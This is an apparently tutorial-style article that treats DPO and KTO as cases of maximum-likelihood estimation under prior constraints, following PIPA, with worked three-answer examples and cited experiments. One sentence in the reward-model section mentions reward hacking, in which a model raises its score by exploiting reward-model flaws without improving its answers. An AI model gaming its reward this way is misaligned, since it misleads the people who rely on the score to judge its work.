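# Offline preference optimisation as maximum-likelihood estimation with prior constraints, with DPO and KTO as cases

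## Training a language model on judged answers without reinforcement learning

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on a fixed set of answers that people or programs have already judged good or bad. "Offline" means that the model writes no new answers to be judged during training. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs made of a better and a worse answer to the same question, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses answers judged one at a time. Their inventors justified them in quite different ways, but Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, proposed a single account of both that treats preference training as statistical estimation. Training uses maximum likelihood to estimate the probability distribution of good answers, and an assumption fixed in advance allows the bad answers to contribute to the estimate.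 Whether this account describes DPO and KTO well is a separate question from whether it leads to better-trained models.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model takes a prompt x, such as a question, and gives a probability to every possible answer y. It does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

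p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities, so training code uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here ln 0.36 ≈ −1.02). Much of the literature calls the model a "policy", a word from reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the full answer as a trajectory.

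Pretraining fits these probabilities to a huge body of general text. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the trainer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the sum of log p(y|x) over them. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. If the data contain ten good answers to one prompt, seven copies of one text and three of another, a flexible enough model will assign the two texts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

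Each answer is labelled c=1 if accepted and c=0 if rejected. SFT estimates p(y|x, c=1), the distribution of answers given that they are good, and does not use the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues find it puzzling that rejected answers could improve this estimate, because the distribution by definition involves only accepted answers and maximum likelihood is already the statistically optimal way to estimate it. In practice, rejected answers often seem to help. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *KTO* that methods using both kinds of answer have consistently beaten SFT alone, although their own first round of experiments found virtually no gain for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

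### Where the judgements come from

In a small maths problem, pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack, and the task is to find the cost of twelve pens. Solution A reads "Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs cost £8." Solution B reads "Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs cost £6." A trainer might have any of three kinds of record about these solutions.

| Kind of data | Example record |
|---|---|
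| Paired | Solution A accepted and solution B rejected, for the same prompt |
| Unpaired, answer-level | Solution B on its own, with the label 0 |
| Unpaired, step-level | Solution B on its own, with the label 1 for its first step and 0 for its second |

Pairs traditionally come from human labellers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the model, after SFT, writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. Some labelling schemes also have people grade how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that teams generally reduce the grade to a winner and a loser before training. He also points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the less wrong one still counts as accepted. This is awkward for any theory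 that treats the label as a property of the answer itself, because a comparison only ranks one answer against another.

For maths, a program can build the pairs by matching a solution that reaches the right result with one that doesn't. Where no such check exists, a second language model can judge the answers. In *OffSeeker* (2026), a report on agents for long research tasks, the researchers had their model make several attempts at each task and a stronger model score them. They then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all.

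Single labels are easier to get than preference pairs. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply produces them, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that they are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preferences. In maths they cost almost nothing because a program can do the labelling. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes the standard check, in which the program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the known one. Any n pairs can also be split into 2n single labels, but single labels can't always be combined into pairs, because a problem that the model always or never solves doesn't provide both a correct and an incorrect answer.

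A check on the final answer passes a solution whose errors cancel, and it fails all of solution B even though half of it is right. Labels for each step give finer feedback. According to Wang and colleagues, these labels can come from a language model acting as judge or from a tree search over continuations of the solution.

### Logistic function, Bradley–Terry model, KL divergence and Bayes' rule

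The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any real number into a number between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.73 at z = 1.

The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function σ to connect scores with choices. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B). With scores of 3 and 2, the judge picks A about 73% of the time. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same probability. Since only the difference matters, comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores.

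The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y)/Q(y)]

If a model gives "£8" and "£6" a probability of 0.5 each before training, and 0.8 and 0.2 after it, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.22, so the order matters. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. In preference training, the old distribution usually comes from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model made after supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm in each term is then the log-ratio, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to a single answer. It is about 0.47 for "£8" here, and both DPO and KTO use it as their basic quantity. Maximum likelihood can also be described using KL divergence,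 because the parameters that make the data most probable also minimise the divergence of the data distribution from the model.

Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability round. For answers and labels it reads

p(c=1|x, y) = p(y|x, c=1) · p(c=1|x) / p(y|x)

Suppose graders accept 40% of all answers to the pens problem. The vague reply "about £8", on which they disagree, makes up 30% of the accepted answers and 5% of the rejected ones. The probability that an answer is this reply and is accepted is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the probability that it is this reply and is rejected is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Given this reply, the probability of acceptance is therefore 0.12/(0.12 + 0.03) = 0.8. The 0.4 is the share of accepted answers, known before anyone reads the reply. The 0.12 is the joint likelihood of the answer and its label, and the 0.8 is the conditional likelihood of the label given the answer.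 Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to get from a language model, which models answers, to a model of labels, which they can fit to both accepted and rejected answers.

### The route through a reward model

Before DPO, training on preferences usually meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adds two stages after SFT. In the first, the trainer fits a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single score r(x, y). The data are pairs and the fit is maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry, so the loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the accepted answer and y⁻ the rejected one. In the second stage the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to increase

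average r(x, y) − β · KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what it was fitted on. Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves variety and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The factor β (beta) sets the penalty's weight. In the example above, suppose "£8" earns a reward of 1 and "£6" a reward of 0. Raising the probability of "£8" from 0.5 to 0.8 then increases the average reward by 0.3 and adds 0.19β to the penalty. The gain exceeds the added penalty at β = 1 but not at β = 2. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference, as it also does in DPO and KTO.

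The case for an offline substitute was mostly practical. PPO uses several large models at once: the one being trained, the reference model, the reward model and usually a "critic" that estimates future reward. Generating answers during training is slow, and Ethayarajh and colleagues describe PPO as quite unstable, especially when it runs across many machines. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) also cite reward hacking, in which the model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model without improving its answers. An offline method needs only the dataset, the model and the reference model. The trainer can also run the reference model over the data once, store its probabilities and unload it, which by Lambert's estimate halves peak memory.

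Offline training corrects mistakes that appear in the dataset, which may not be the mistakes the model currently makes. In Zhao and colleagues' general account of the trade-off, outside data can show a model behaviour it would rarely produce itself, while training on its own newly generated output improves it in the situations it actually reaches. In Lambert's reading of the controlled comparisons, DPO and its variants are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. He also holds that the choice of offline loss matters far less than the starting model and the data, which is a reason for caution when one loss beats another by a few points.

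### From DPO to PIPA

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023. It replaces the two stages of RLHF with a single loss on pairs of answers, which they derived as a maximum-likelihood objective. Lambert credits an earlier method, SLiC-HF, as the first of this kind. SLiC-HF forces a margin between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse answer, but few people adopted it. DPO also took some months to be adopted, partly because it needed surprisingly low learning rates. The chat model Zephyr-β made DPO popular in October 2023, and the developers of Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B later used it or variants of it.

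KTO followed in February 2024. Ethayarajh and colleagues based the shape of its objective on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. They explicitly presented KTO as an alternative to maximising likelihood. It maximises the utility of answers instead, and needs only a good-or-bad label for each one.

In February 2025, Wang and colleagues returned to a statistical approach with PIPA (Prior-Informed Preference Alignment). Their framework includes DPO and KTO as cases that differ in their prior constraint and their loss. A prior constraint is an assumption that fixes part of the joint distribution of answers and labels, usually by setting that part equal to the reference model. Wang and colleagues also used the framework to derive two estimators of their own, PIPA-M and PIPA-N.

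By 2026, offline preference training often served as a stage between SFT and online reinforcement learning. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained web-search agents of 9 and 27 billion parameters by SFT, then KTO, then reinforcement learning on fresh searches. They labelled a search desirable if it was complete and the evidence it found supported its answer, and undesirable if it gave a wrong answer, timed out or continued after the agent had enough evidence. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the larger agent scored 65.0% after SFT, 66.5% after KTO and 75.5% after reinforcement learning. The gain after KTO was three correct answers, too few to rule out chance, and most of the total gain came from the online stage.

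Other teams arrange the stages differently. DPO is the middle stage of the pipeline in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, while *OffSeeker* uses DPO specifically to avoid the cost of online training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that goes straight from SFT to reinforcement learning, with no preference stage, because a program can check the answer to every training prompt.

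## How a prior assumption lets rejected answers inform the estimate

In *PIPA*, Li, Wang and Liu set out to estimate p(y|x, c=1), the distribution of accepted answers, from labelled answers of both kinds. One prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, is enough to follow their argument. Suppose that graders accept half of all answers to it, and that the probabilities are these:

| | A | B | C |
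|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Accepted answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rejected answers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that graders accept the answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Mixing the accepted and rejected answers half and half gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2 for C. The mixture equals the reference model, as it would if the reference model had written the answers and graders had then sorted them. The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which gives 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.25 for C.

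With enough data, SFT on the accepted answers gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is the distribution sought. Rejected answers can therefore improve the estimate only when data are limited. A method that converges to a different distribution as data grow is estimating something other than the distribution of accepted answers.

### The likelihood without a constraint

Over the whole dataset, the logarithm of the joint likelihood is the total of three sums:

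Σ log p(c|x) over all answers
+ Σ log p(y|x, c=1) over accepted answers
+ Σ log p(y|x, c=0) over rejected answers

If each sum has its own parameters, we can maximise each one separately. The second sum is the SFT objective, which includes no rejected answers. With 1,000 labelled answers in the proportions above, the accepted ones are 300 copies of A, 150 of B and 50 of C. Replacing all 500 rejected answers with copies of C would change the estimated rejected distribution to (0, 0, 1) but leave the accepted one at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

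The splitting argument depends on the assumption of separate parameters. A right and a wrong solution to a maths problem share vocabulary, layout and often most of their steps, so a network can learn something useful from either. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers. It scored 41.67% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 52.75% for a copy trained on correct solutions to the same problems and 10% for the standard instruction-tuned version. The solutions came from a dataset named after R1, a strong reasoning model, so much of the gain may come from copying R1's way of working. Still, the result shows that rejected answers can contain information about good ones that the splitting argument leaves out.

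Rejected answers also help to choose among given answers, even when the parameters are separate. The experiments in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a language model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on incorrect answers. Choosing the option with the highest ratio of the first copy's probability to the second's was significantly more accurate than using a model trained on correct answers alone. In the three-answer example, these ratios are 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 1/3 for C. Using the ratios to choose an answer does not change the distribution from which the first copy generates answers.

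### The constrained problem

To make the rejected answers count towards the accepted distribution itself, Li and colleagues link the two distributions by an assumption fixed in advance. The preprint of *PIPA* gives the general form:

minimise DataLoss(p, p_data) subject to p ∈ PriorInfo

Here p is the model's joint distribution of answers and labels, p_data is the data distribution, and PriorInfo is the set of distributions that satisfy the prior constraint. In that version, Li and colleagues leave the data loss unspecified. For their first estimator, they choose the KL divergence of the model's joint distribution from the data's, which amounts to maximising the joint likelihood. In the version published at ICML, they fix the data loss to −log p(c|x, y), so training maximises the conditional likelihood of the label.

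Without a prior constraint, the preprint's joint likelihood gives SFT, while the conference version's conditional likelihood recovers only the chances of acceptance, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25. Many different distributions of accepted answers fit these chances. If the three answers occurred equally often, for example, the accepted answers would be about 44% A, 37% B and 19% C. The conditional likelihood therefore needs some assumption about how often answers occur to give a language model. It also fits DPO and KTO less neatly, since DPO's loss compares two answers and KTO's uses the probability of the label without the logarithm.

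Li and colleagues use two constraints:

- On all answers: p(y|x) equals the reference model. This gives the estimator PIPA-M.
- On rejected answers: p(y|x, c=0) equals the reference model. This gives PIPA-N, and on their reading DPO and KTO make the same assumption.

### When the reference describes all answers

Write a(y) for the probability of an answer among accepted ones, b(y) for its probability among rejected ones, and s for the share of accepted answers. The constraint on all answers is then

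s · a(y) + (1 − s) · b(y) = ref(y)

and solving for the rejected distribution gives

b(y) = [ref(y) − s · a(y)]/(1 − s)

The rejected distribution no longer has parameters of its own. If a model gives C a high probability among accepted answers, it must give C a low probability among rejected answers, so every rejected C is evidence against a high a(C).

*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for a method in which a model answers maths questions and a program checks the results. It proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood on the rejected answers alone recovers the accepted distribution, provided the share s is known. In the example, the relation recovers the accepted probabilities: (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.6 for A and, by the same calculation, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C.

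Under this constraint it makes no difference whether the trainer maximises the joint or the conditional likelihood. The two are related by

log p(y, c|x) = log p(c|x, y) + log p(y|x)

and the constraint fixes the last term. They differ by a constant, so they have the same maximum. Li and colleagues point out this equivalence for PIPA-M.

For a single prompt, the maximum has a simple form if the model can represent any distribution. The estimate of a(y) is the reference probability of the answer multiplied by the fraction of its copies that graders accepted, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. Suppose a small sample contains 24 answers:

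| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted copies | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Rejected copies | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| SFT estimate | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Estimate with the constraint | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

By chance, C makes up a third of this sample instead of a fifth, and SFT carries this sampling error into its estimate. The constrained estimate takes the frequency of each answer from the reference model. It uses the sample only for the acceptance rates (6/10, 3/6 and 2/8), which can't be computed without the rejected answers.

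The sample is idealised because its acceptance rates are exactly right. In large random samples from the example, the constrained estimates of A and B have about half the variance of the SFT estimates, and the estimate of C has about 28% less, according to the usual approximation for the variance of a ratio. Rejected answers can improve on SFT's maximum-likelihood estimates because SFT is optimal only when nothing is known about how often answers occur overall. Real datasets have only a few answers to each prompt, so the gain there depends on how well the network carries over what it learns about acceptance from one prompt to another.

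The gain also depends on whether the constraint is true. In *NFT* it holds by construction, because the model being trained wrote all the answers and becomes the new reference after each round. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) justifies it in the same way for answers that the reference model wrote and people labelled. This justification does not apply when other models or human writers wrote the answers.

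Higuchi and Suzuki also assume that s is the same for every prompt, which is much less plausible, since a model may solve one problem nine times in ten and another once in ten. Because b(y) can't be negative, a(y) can't exceed ref(y)/s, so setting s too high can hold a(y) below its correct value. With s = 0.5, for example, no answer can more than double its reference probability. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, rely on this limit to keep training stable. On one dataset they set s to 0.39 for all prompts, because 39% of the answers in the data were accepted. No answer can then become more than 2.6 times as likely, but if the reference model solves a problem once in ten attempts, correct answers should become ten times as likely. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption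 may fail on both of their datasets, but report that performance did not depend much on the value chosen. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by having the network estimate the share separately for each prompt.

The results of *NFT* suggest that rejected answers help when the constraint holds. Chen and colleagues compared NFT with training only on the model's own correct answers, using the same questions. Across six maths benchmarks, NFT averaged 51.7% against 48.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 59.2% against 52.8% for a 32-billion-parameter model. At the larger size, training on correct answers alone achieved about four-fifths of NFT's improvement over the untrained model. Chen and colleagues had to limit the weight of wrong answers in the loss, so this isn't a pure test of the likelihood argument. When they loosened the limit, which brought training closer to exact maximum likelihood,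 performance fell. Training was also online, with fresh answers in every round, so the comparison is weaker evidence about training on a fixed dataset.

### When the reference describes rejected answers

Suppose instead that b(y) = ref(y). In the joint likelihood, the sum over rejected answers becomes a sum of log ref(y), which has no adjustable parameters. The sum over accepted answers is still the SFT objective, so maximising the joint likelihood gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) again, and the rejected answers affect only the estimate of s. Unlike the other constraint, this one does not couple the two distributions, because it fixes the distribution of rejected answers and leaves the distribution of accepted answers free.

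Rejected answers matter here only because Li and colleagues maximise the conditional likelihood instead. By Bayes' rule the chance of acceptance is

p(c=1|x, y) = s · a(y)/[s · a(y) + (1 − s) · ref(y)]

Each rejected answer contributes the logarithm of one minus this quantity, which contains a(y). Lowering a(C) makes the model's prediction for a rejected C more accurate, so rejected copies of C lower its probability.

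In the example, maximising the conditional likelihood also gives a different solution from SFT. At the SFT solution, with s = 0.5, the formula predicts acceptance with probability 0.55 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.33 for C, but the true values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25. The predictions are wrong because the constraint assumes that rejected answers follow the reference model's distribution, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), when they actually follow (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Conditional training can correct the predictions only by changing a(y), so it raises a(A) above 0.6 and lowers a(C) below 0.1. The predictions then fit the labels better, but a(y) is no longer the distribution of accepted answers.

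If the constraint were true, both likelihoods would converge on the accepted distribution, and SFT would get there at least as efficiently. The conditional objective would then be a case of noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a model by training it to tell real data from samples of a known "noise" distribution, with accepted answers as the data and rejected answers as the noise. This method is popular for models whose probabilities are hard to normalise (make add up to 1). A language model is normalised by design, since its next-token probabilities always add up to 1. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, note that for normalised models the method's error in large samples can't be lower than that of maximum likelihood. With equal amounts of data and noise drawn from the same distribution, the mean squared error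 is twice the minimum.

So the statistical case for using rejected answers is much weaker under this constraint. If the reference model describes the rejected answers correctly, SFT is already efficient; if it doesn't, the conditional likelihood converges on a distribution other than the accepted one. That distribution may still make a better model. In the example, it gives more probability to A, the answer that graders are most likely to accept, but this argument is about the quality of answers, not the accuracy of an estimate.

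### Joint and conditional likelihood in general

*Discriminative models, not discriminative training* (Minka, 2005) compares two ways of fitting a model of labelled data. One maximises the joint likelihood, which is the probability of the data and labels together, and the other maximises the conditional likelihood, which is the probability of the labels given the data. *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators* (Liang and Jordan, 2008) compares how well they predict labels in large samples, for a broad class of models called exponential families. When the model's assumptions are true, maximising the joint likelihood gives the lower error, because it also uses the information in the data being classified. In the paper's example with two binary variables, its error is three-quarters that of maximising the conditional likelihood. When the model is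 misspecified, meaning that its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data, maximising the conditional likelihood gives the lower error.

The second result concerns predicting labels, which in preference training means judging an answer already written. It therefore doesn't establish that conditional training under a false constraint is better for writing answers. A model that judges A, B and C more accurately may not give a better estimate of how often each occurs among accepted answers. Liang and Jordan also warn that their large-sample analysis exaggerates the effect of very small errors in the model. With a moderate amount of data, the joint likelihood may still do better when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

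Bishop and Lasserre (2007) discuss a view they credit to Minka, that a model trained on the conditional likelihood is "fundamentally a new model". This view applies well to the constraint on rejected answers. Conditional training keeps the formula for the chance of acceptance but drops any assumption about how often answers occur. In the new model, a(y) is a quantity that helps predict labels, and it equals the accepted distribution only if the reference model actually describes the rejected answers.

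### The reference model used in practice

Neither constraint holds exactly in the experiments of Li and colleagues. They use the SFT model as the reference in both PIPA-M and PIPA-N, which avoids an extra round of training and matches DPO and KTO. But SFT has already fitted that model to accepted answers. They acknowledge that the reference should ideally describe all answers in PIPA-M and rejected answers in PIPA-N.

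In the example, if SFT has worked perfectly, PIPA-M's reference is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) instead of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying by the chances of acceptance and rescaling gives about (0.67, 0.28, 0.05). These are the proportions that would result if the SFT model wrote new answers and graders accepted them at the same rates as before, so training has in effect selected for acceptance twice. This is a worse estimate of the accepted answers in the dataset than SFT gives, though a model that answers A more often may well score higher.

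Li and colleagues tested more suitable references by training one model on all the answers and another on the rejected ones alone, but accuracy did not improve. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, PIPA-M went from 78.24% to 77.86% and PIPA-N from 79.98% to 79.83%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, PIPA-M fell from 51.82% to 50.60% and PIPA-N from 52.78% to 50.84%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models needed more than a few passes over the data to learn these distributions accurately. Another possible explanation is that selecting twice had helped by pushing the model further towards good answers, and a more accurate reference removed that benefit.

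## DPO as a likelihood for pairs

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective. In *PIPA*, Wang and colleagues later derived the same formula by using Bayes' rule to model which of two answers is the accepted one. Both derivations give a likelihood, which is used to estimate a reward in the first and the distribution of accepted answers in the second. The trained model is itself the estimate of that distribution only when β is 1.

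### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Take a single prompt, and write m(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to an answer. The reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF maximises

Σ m(y) · [r(y) − β log(m(y)/ref(y))]

If the model can represent any distribution, the best choice is

m\*(y) = ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all answers. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(m\*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

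β log Z − β · KL(m‖m\*)

The first term does not depend on m. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when m equals m\*, so m\* maximises the objective. In the pens example, "£8" has a reward of 1, "£6" has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The best model then gives "£8" a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.62 at β = 2.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

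P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β log[m(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)] − β log[m(y⁻)/ref(y⁻)])

The DPO loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of this probability. The probability is a conditional likelihood because it takes the two answers as given and measures how well the model predicts the annotator's choice between them. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function can be written as β log(m/ref), for some model m, after adding a constant to all the rewards for each prompt. Adding these constants changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model, so writing rewards in this form loses no generality.

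With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference model to predict the same preference. Suppose training raises the probability of "£8" from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers that of "£6" from 0.5 to 0.2. The two log-ratios then differ by ln 4. At β = 1, the model predicts that an annotator prefers "£8" with probability 0.8, but at β = 0.1 it predicts only 0.53. To predict 0.8 at β = 0.1, "£8" would have to be 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as "£6" under the model.

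Each training step pushes log m(y⁺) up and log m(y⁻) down, but it may not achieve both. Both pushes have a weight of β times the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

### The same loss from Bayes' rule

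The proof in *PIPA* starts from a different model of the data. One answer is drawn from the accepted distribution a(y), another is drawn independently from the rejected distribution b(y), and a fair coin toss determines their order. An observer who sees only the two answers, y₁ and y₂, must infer which one was accepted.

The probability of getting these answers with the accepted one first is ½ · a(y₁) · b(y₂). With the accepted one second, it is ½ · b(y₁) · a(y₂). By Bayes' rule,

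P(y₁ is accepted | y₁, y₂) = a(y₁)b(y₂) / [a(y₁)b(y₂) + b(y₁)a(y₂)]

Now impose the prior constraint that rejected answers follow the reference model, and let the trained model m stand for the accepted distribution:

m(y₁)ref(y₂) / [m(y₁)ref(y₂) + ref(y₁)m(y₂)]

Dividing the top and bottom by m(y₁)ref(y₂) gives 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where

d = log[m(y₁)/ref(y₁)] − log[m(y₂)/ref(y₂)]

This is σ(d), and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss with β = 1.

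Wang and colleagues also assume that both labels have probability one half. This is harmless for pairs, because the likelihood of a pair concerns only the order of the two answers. Suppose a trainer draws answers from a population in which graders accept a share s, and keeps the pairs that contain one accepted and one rejected answer. The factor s(1 − s) then multiplies the probabilities of both orders and cancels. DPO therefore doesn't require the share of accepted answers, which methods for single labels have to estimate or assume.

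The constraint on rejected answers is also not needed to obtain a Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, Bayes' rule already gives a Bradley–Terry model with log[a(y)/b(y)] as the score, whatever the distributions a and b are. The constraint affects only how to interpret the trained model, because it turns an estimate of the ratio a/b into an estimate of a.

### What the loss converges to

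With unlimited pairs and a model that can represent any distribution, the predicted probability matches the true one for every pair. This requires [m(y)/ref(y)]^β to be proportional to a(y)/b(y), so

m(y) ∝ ref(y) · [a(y)/b(y)]^(1/β)

In the example with answers A, B and C, this gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Accepted answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Accepted/rejected ratio | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
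| DPO at β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| DPO at β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At β = 1, DPO does not recover the accepted distribution because the rejected answers follow (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) rather than the reference model. If they followed the reference model, the result would be exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). At β = 0.1, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, and the model almost always answers A.

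The theorem in *PIPA* has no β in it. To extend it, define a further distribution q by

q(y) ∝ m(y)^β · ref(y)^(1−β)

Then q/ref is proportional to (m/ref)^β, and for any β the DPO loss is the likelihood from the theorem with q in place of m. The loss therefore estimates q, and in the example the estimate converges to (0.67, 0.27, 0.06) for every β. The trainer uses m, which equals q only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, m is proportional to q¹⁰/ref⁹, which extrapolates from the reference model far past q.

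Wang and colleagues themselves ran DPO at β = 0.1, the same value as the DPO baseline in *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026). At that setting DPO still maximises the likelihood of the labels, but the trained model doesn't estimate the distribution of accepted answers, even if the constraint on rejected answers holds. The data can't determine β, since a flexible model reaches the same maximum likelihood at every β. The RLHF derivation explains β better. In that derivation, maximising the likelihood estimates a reward, here log(a/b) up to a constant, and β sets how far the trainer wants to move the model to increase that reward.

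Maths problems cause a further difficulty because a checker accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one, which makes a/b infinite for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so no finite gap is optimal for any β. In practice, how far the model moves from the reference depends on the learning rate and when training stops. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss partly to avoid this problem. The constraint on rejected answers also can't hold for such data if the reference model sometimes solves the problem, because that model gives probability to correct solutions, which are never rejected.

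### Pairs that an annotator has ranked

In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both answers and a person picks the better one. Each pair adds one accepted and one rejected answer to the data, so an equal mixture of the two follows the reference distribution. This is the constraint of PIPA-M, with a share of one half. *PIPA* instead attributes to DPO the constraint that rejected answers alone follow the reference model. That could hold only if accepted answers followed it too, in which case the annotator's choices would on average favour no answer over another. The constraint is therefore false for the kind of data DPO was designed for whenever there is a preference to learn. DPO can still work on such data, because its original derivation needs only the Bradley–Terry model.

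Ranked pairs also differ from independent draws because how often an answer is chosen depends on the answers it is compared with. Suppose an annotator follows Bradley–Terry with the ratios 1.5, 1 and 0.33 for A, B and C, and judges random pairs from the reference model. A, B and C then make up 59%, 30% and 11% of the chosen answers, and A beats C 82% of the time. Shuffling the chosen and rejected answers into new pairs would lower that last figure to 80%. The difference is small here, but it can be large when the pairs aren't random. For example, an annotator who only compares C with worse answers will always choose C. A method that treats chosen answers as independent draws would count this in C's favour, while the Bradley–Terry model accounts for how weak the alternatives were.

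The account in *PIPA* fits program-checked data better. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues paired each correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem, but a solution's label doesn't depend on what it is paired with.

### The annotator's own distribution

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) had already treated preference training as density estimation, the task of recovering a probability distribution from data. They assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p\*(y) and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability p\*(y₁)/[p\*(y₁) + p\*(y₂)]. This is the Luce choice rule from mathematical psychology, which is the same as Bradley–Terry with log p\* as the score.

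They prove that under this rule the best-fitting reward model r satisfies e^r ∝ p\*, so e^r matches the annotator's distribution up to a constant factor. They checked this by simulation, using a distribution over numbers from −10 to 10 with a narrow peak at −2.5 and a broader one at 2.5. After 32,768 comparisons, a small network had closely reproduced both peaks.

DPO gives something different, the product of the reference model and a power of the annotator's distribution:

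m(y) ∝ ref(y) · p\*(y)^(1/β)

In the three-answer example, p\* is proportional to a/b, or (0.53, 0.35, 0.12). Multiplying by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives (0.67, 0.27, 0.06) again. Dumoulin and colleagues tested the formula on their two-peaked distribution, starting from a model with one broad hump and using β = 1, 4 and 16. The trained models behaved as the formula predicts. However, the exponent flattens the annotator's distribution at β = 4 and 16 but sharpens it greatly at β = 0.1, which they didn't test.

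DPO can also recover p\* exactly if the annotator judges answers by how much they improve on the reference model. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that this could happen when people correct for the basic fluency of the text. But the annotator's choices would have to follow the DPO formula, including the β that the trainer happened to pick, which seems a strong assumption.

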